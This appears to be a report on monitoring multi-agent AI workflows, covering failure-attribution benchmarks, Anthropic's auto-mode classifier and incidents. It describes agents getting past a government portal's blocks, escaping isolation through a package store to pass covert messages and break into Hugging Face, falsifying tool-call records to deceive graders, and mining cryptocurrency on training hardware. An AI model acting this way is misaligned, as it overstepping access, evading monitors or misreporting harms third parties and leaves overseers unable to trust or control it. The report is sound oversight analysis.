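*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025, a different team from Skynet's) introduces Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The task is to identify the decisive step, the earliest one whose correction would turn the failure into a success. Three experts spent about 84 hours labeling the failures, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels.

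GPT-4o named the right agent in 53.5% of cases when it read the whole log at once. When it judged one step at a time, which was slower, it found the right step in only 14.2% of cases. Random guessing would have averaged about 21% for the agent and 12% for the step. Accuracy fell to almost zero on the longest logs (93 to 130 steps), which suggests that these methods would be unreliable for diagnosing runaway agents.

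The results were more useful in aggregate. Across many runs that failed on one system, all three methods tested correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. Counting a prediction as correct if it fell within five steps of the actual error raised the best step accuracy on that system to 43%, so an alert could point to a range of steps instead of a single one.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can identify the type and location of each error in a trace. Four annotators with software experience marked 841 errors in 148 traces. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18% on research traces and 5% on coding traces. The coding traces averaged over 600,000 tokens, too long for three of the eight models to read.

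Scores have risen a lot since then.

| Test | Best result, May 2025 | Best result, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When: step, in automatically generated teams | 26% | 52% |
| Who&When: step, in a hand-built team | 14% | 28% |
| TRAIL: type and location, research traces | 18% | 44% |
| TRAIL: type and location, coding traces | 5% | 10% |

The 14% for the hand-built team came from o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, judging one step at a time. The newer Who&When figures are the best published results that Naagarajan and Streif list. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) claims the best step accuracy among the methods it compares, but still finds the step at fault much harder to identify than the agent at fault.

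The newer TRAIL figures come from Sauron running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model scored only 22% and 4% when it read each trace in a single pass, so most of the gain came from looking up and checking evidence. Running Sauron with Sol was expensive, at about $5.70 per trace. The cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra scored 40% and 7% at about $1.40 per trace. Sanayei and colleagues count the share of marked errors that a system finds, which doesn't penalise false reports. They also match locations by their own rules, so the comparison with the 2025 figures is approximate.

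A fixed rule can score high on step accuracy without analysing the failure. On one set of customer-service runs, Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the last step was right 96% of the time, because most of those agents had given up and the labels marked the point where they did. Using replay, they could confirm a decisive step in only 11.1% of the 596 failures they checked. On Who&When, the best fixed rule of this kind scores only 16% for the generated teams and 12% for the hand-built one, so the 2026 results are a real improvement. Teams that test a fault-finder should compare it with such a rule.

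Finding the critical step in long runs remains difficult. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 34% on this task across several kinds of agent. On coding runs that averaged 120 steps, it scored 24%, and one rival method scored 2%. Delay and computation may be easier to reduce. *StepFinder* (2026) uses a language model only to convert each step into numbers, which a smaller program then analyses. It reports better results on Who&When than methods based on language models, with much less delay and computation.

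### Error rates from a monitor in daily use

The most detailed figures from a working monitor concern dangerous actions rather than costs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage design. Rules approve safe actions, such as reading a file. A model quickly checks each remaining action and reasons at length only about those it flags.

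| Stage | Harmless actions blocked, of 10,000 real tool calls | Dangerous actions missed, of 52 real cases |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms but let through more dangerous actions. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, precision would rise from about 1% to 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

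The tool calls came from Anthropic employees. The 52 dangerous actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the sample leaves out actions nobody noticed, and the true miss rate may be higher. The sample is also small. If 17% means 9 of the 52, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%.

If each harmless action has a 0.4% chance of being wrongly blocked and the errors are independent, a run with 100 harmless actions has about a 33% chance of at least one wrong block. Anthropic limits the harm by returning the reason for the block to the agent, which can then try something else. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the system asks a person, or ends the run if nobody is there.

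In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. The commands were designed to be clearly dangerous, so this was an easier test than the 52 real cases.

Anthropic also compared manually approved sessions with auto mode sessions, using real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. A model graded the sessions, and users may choose auto mode for different kinds of work, so the classifier may not explain the whole difference.

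A harder test gave a much worse result. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an experiment with 253 actions on tasks such as deleting old code branches and cancelling jobs. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised and blocked 19.8% of the acceptable ones. Claude Opus labelled the actions, with human checks. The rules let some of the missed actions through before they reached the classifier, but the classifier also missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it judged.

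besthub.dev explains that this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the experiment placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side to make the boundary hard to judge. When a vendor quotes a single error rate, a builder should therefore ask which actions were tested and who labelled them.

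## What automated monitoring misses as a form of oversight

A supervisor can pass every test its builders devise and still miss agents that break the rules, because the tests cover only faults that someone thought of. Such misses matter much less when the aim is to save money, since hard limits cap the loss anyway, than when an organisation relies on the supervisor for oversight, which means that people can find out what the agents are doing and correct or stop them.

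### Harm that costs almost nothing

Deleting a database takes about as many tokens as listing its contents. At the prices given earlier, an agent that reads 10,000 tokens and writes a 200-token command spends $0.022 in either case, so a cost alarm would not have caught the agent that deleted PocketOS's database.

In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026), who work for the data security company Cyera, tried to count how often agents cause each kind of harm. Out of 7,246 public reports of AI incidents, they verified 344 that concerned businesses and classed 137 incidents as real-world damage. Their text and chart give different counts.

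| Kind of damage | Count in the text | Count in the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted data or code | 65 | 69 |
| Disrupted services | 30 | 30 |
| Hidden corruption, such as invented records | 23 | 29 |
| Financial harm | 19 | 10 |
| Sum | 137 | 138 |

Only the counts in the text add up to the stated total, so they are probably more reliable than those in the chart. In either version, deletions outnumber cases of financial harm by more than three to one. That fits the argument but is weak evidence of how often each actually happens. Halamish and Tokarev acknowledge that public reports favour dramatic incidents, and few companies would publicise a wasted $500. Cyera also has a commercial reason to stress data loss.

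A spending monitor would miss even some of the financial cases. One user reported that a coding agent, asked to close a single trading position, moved about 1,446 USDT (a digital currency tied to the US dollar) into another trading account without approval. The transfer put the user's money at risk but used very few tokens.

Builders can deal with many of these cases by checking actions as well as costs. Halamish and Tokarev recommend requiring approval before deletions, transfers and other irreversible actions, and they estimate that this would cover most of the deletions they counted. Requiring approval works because ordinary code can recognise a delete command, but it is harder to recognise that an agent has read something it had no right to read.

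An incident in Australia shows why. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines tried to get information from a statistics portal run by Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The portal blocked some of its requests. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent got around the blocks and reached non-public files. OpenAI says the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company found no evidence of access to patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact relatively minor.

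The agent may also have visited three other government sites, where Marles said its behaviour appeared entirely normal. Its job on all four sites was to look up statistics, so token or request counts give no reason to single out the site where it exceeded its permission. The blocked requests are a better signal. A supervisor could flag any agent that obtains a file soon after the same site blocks one of its requests, although this would also flag agents that mistype a password and then log in correctly.

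Nobody seems to have noticed the breach when it happened. OpenAI found it during a review of its models' past activity, which it began after a larger incident in July. The Geek's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал сайт австралийского правительства*, a Russian news item and a weak source, dates the discovery to August. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. The government's systems had also missed it, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that an official investigation will examine why.

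### Faults that are already part of the baseline

A supervisor that learns from past runs treats whatever happened in them as normal. If a fault began before those runs, the supervisor will raise an alarm only when the fault gets worse in a way the supervisor measures.

In the larger incident in July, for example, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. They got past both restrictions by misusing an internal software store that OpenAI had provided for installing packages, and they left messages there for other agents.

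After the break-in, OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model involved. In a technical report published in August 2026, it said that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant during training, but the rate of serious cases, such as sharing data that agents weren't meant to share, rose sharply. If agents sent 100 unauthorised messages a day throughout training and the number of serious ones grew from 2 to 20, a supervisor that only counted messages would miss the tenfold increase.

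The first known message in the store dates from 12 May, about two months before the break-in. If a team had spent two to four weeks in June collecting a baseline, as AWS advises, it would have recorded the messages as ordinary activity.

A builder can avoid this by basing some rules on the workflow's design instead of its history. If agents are supposed to be isolated, any message between them is a fault, however long they have been sending them. This rule only works if the supervisor has a record of the messages. It also helps if someone reads a sample of ordinary runs before accepting them as the baseline. A person who read fifty of these traces in June might have asked why agents were leaving notes in a software store.

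### Activity outside the recorded channels

A graph of permitted links, like the one described earlier, would not have exposed these messages. OpenAI had given each agent access to the software store, where the conversation took place, so the graph would have shown many agents connected to the store and none connected to each other.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The three investigators, who worked for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI.

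OpenAI had a security tool that watched activity in the research environment, and other alerts covered failing services. It also had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it acts, but these had mainly covered employees' use of coding agents rather than training and tests. The filters that block hacking requests in OpenAI's products were off because the test was meant to measure how well the models could hack.

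The table follows OpenAI's own account.

| Date in 2026 | What came to light | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the messages, and some forbidden internet access | No response described |
| 27 June | The security tool flagged unusual network activity | Staff traced it to the test and found the messages; on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
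| 5 July | An alert followed heavy agent activity that had put the store out of service | Staff found that agents had administrator access, took the store offline and rebuilt it; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | No alert reported while agents broke into Hugging Face | None |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask about its own data |
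| 19 July | The security tool flagged unusual account activity | Staff began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved | OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably involved |

OpenAI took about nine days to connect its agents with the break-in, and had received several warnings before it began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the messages or their significance. The METR and Redwood investigators didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response, which were outside the agreed scope.

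Records can also be false. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified the record of some tool calls in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they examined, or about 7%. The cases were small, obvious tests, and the agents were trying to deceive the program that scored them, not people. The investigators couldn't rule out subtler cases. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. That is hard to reconcile with the falsified outputs in the transcripts it supplied, unless its monitors read a separate record. Comparing transcripts with the gateway's records, as described earlier, reduces the risk.

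OpenAI's main remedy is to extend chain-of-thought monitoring to all work in which a model has tools. The agents often wrote openly about cheating, and OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI had already studied this incident in detail when it made the claim, and it gave no false-alarm rate. Someone would also have had to act on the page, and people had received two earlier alerts without permanently stopping the tests.

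Flagging long runs without progress is much simpler and might have helped too. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, some of which were probably impossible. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that came up in the agents' messages. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to join in. The flags wouldn't have shown what the agents were doing, but they would have pointed a reviewer towards the right runs.

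### Supervisors that share the agents' mistakes

A supervisor built on the same model as the agents may find their mistakes convincing. The same problem limits the value of adding a second supervisor. Let m be the share of faults that each supervisor misses, and c the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if both always miss the same faults. The share that both miss is

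m² + c × m × (1 − m).

Two supervisors that each miss 20% of faults will together miss 4% if their misses are independent, 12% if their misses have a correlation of 0.5, and 20% if the correlation is 1. In the last case, the second supervisor adds cost without catching any more faults.

Different language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 of them in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on four-option questions would agree only a third of the time. Errors overlapped more among models from the same company, but those of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even across companies. Using a supervisor model from another provider therefore protects against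 shared mistakes less than one might hope.

A related study, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025), found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. Both studies mainly used exam-style questions and similar tasks, so they don't measure how often a supervisor and an agent would miss the same fault in a live workflow.

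The Hugging Face investigation gives a more direct, though less systematic, view. The transcripts were too long to read by hand, so Wijk and colleagues used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. They found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, and had given the change a harmless-looking description. The analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had another analysis agent re-examine the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because other agents had approved the change.

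Sharing a model can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.6 Sol powered only about 5% of the agents in the attack and a different OpenAI model powered nearly all the rest. Reading a long record written from one agent's point of view may be enough to sway the reader. The investigators also couldn't rule out that the model had deliberately misled them, although they found no specific case.

Outsiders can deliberately influence a supervisor agent. In 2026, Mandiant responded to a series of attacks by a group whose methods included manipulating security scanners built on language models through the text those scanners read.

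A language model can still be a useful supervisor despite these weaknesses. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI ran the reviewing model from its coding product on some of the runs behind the break-in and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. But it is unwise to rely on a model alone. Besides the hard limits and restricted permissions described earlier, it also helps to have a person read a random sample of approved steps, because a person can find errors that two similar models would both miss.

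### People who respond too slowly or defer to the machine

On 27 June, the monitoring tool raised an alert and staff correctly identified the cause, but they failed to stop the run. The suspicious network activity may have seemed tolerable because it is also expected in a test of hacking skills. The break-in at Hugging Face began two weeks later.

On 19 July, five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the test. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including passwords and keys for OpenAI's own security tools.

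The opposite problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's judgement without enough checking. It affects experts as well as the tired testers in Anthropic's study of permission requests. Wijk and colleagues' only task was to establish what had happened, but their analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators say they had to defer to those agents to a substantial extent. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. They also used about $400,000 in model credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. An on-call engineer with 20 alerts to read will have less time and money for checking, and will probably be less sceptical of what the agents report.

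OpenAI has since changed its rules for severe alerts. It aims to have its monitors notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers.

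The most useful change in the new rule is that staff would need a strong reason to let a run continue. On 27 June, the run continued because nobody saw a strong enough reason to stop it. The rule would interrupt more work, especially when most alerts are false. It suits harm that builds up over days, as it did at Hugging Face. The approval rules and hard limits described earlier are still needed for faster harm, such as a deleted database or the accounting agent's $50,000 in an hour.

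### Misconduct that infrastructure alarms exposed

Alarms on machines and networks can also reveal misconduct that nobody was looking for. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, an agent developed by an Alibaba-backed team. During training, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining and attempts to reach internal systems.

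The team at first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker. But the violations kept recurring across runs, with no clear pattern in time. The team compared the firewall's timestamps with the agent's traces and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent called tools and ran code. The agent had diverted graphics processors from its own training to mining, although it had not been prompted to do so and no task required it.

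Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) reports that alarms went off and ROME was stopped. According to the team's own account, however, the violations recurred across several runs before anyone identified the cause. The account also shows how two kinds of record can complement each other, since the firewall showed only that something was wrong, and the team could identify the agent from traces that hadn't raised an alarm.

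The alarm came from network monitoring rather than cost monitoring, even though the mining raised the team's costs. A cost alarm might catch a similar case, depending on what it measures. Suppose a team rents 100 processors for training at $2 an hour each, and an agent diverts ten of them to mining. The bill stays at $200 an hour, so an alarm on total spending would not go off. But only 90 processors are now doing the training, so each unit of useful work costs 11% more, and the cost per completed task would show the increase.

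Heavy resource use also exposed part of what OpenAI's agents were doing. They had held administrator access to the software store since 26 June, but staff discovered this only because the agents' activity put the store out of service on 4 July. An alarm can also lead to the discovery of other incidents. The review OpenAI began after the break-in uncovered the Medicare breach, which had happened three weeks before the break-in and had set off no known alarm.

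These cases are a good reason to keep resource alarms even in a workflow where money is no concern. They are weak evidence of how often such alarms work, because misconduct that uses few resources rarely gets recorded. If the ROME agent had read a confidential file instead of mining, the firewall might not have flagged anything.

### What official texts ask for

The European Union's AI Act has the most specific rules, but they apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit decisions or the safety of certain products. A workflow that writes competitor reports wouldn't normally count. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to:

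- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly, and disregard or reverse it
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state.

Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system according to the developer's instructions, suspend its use if it may present a serious enough risk, and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

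These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

A supervisor agent could do much of the monitoring and keep the logs, but it couldn't satisfy Article 14 or Article 26 on its own, because both require human oversight. An organisation would also be in a weak position if its only human oversight was an on-call engineer who approved whatever the supervisor recommended. Article 14 explicitly mentions automation bias, and Article 26 requires the person overseeing the system to have real authority.

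Singapore's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, advises organisations to limit in advance what agents can do and access, make people meaningfully accountable for them, use technical controls throughout an agent's life, and help users act responsibly. It recommends human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. Automated monitoring is one of the technical controls, so an organisation that relied on monitoring alone would leave most of the framework unaddressed.

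In 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also published a report on monitoring deployed AI systems. NIST develops standards and guidance but doesn't regulate companies. A builder can therefore use the report to look for gaps in a monitoring plan, but can't cite it as proof that the plan is adequate.
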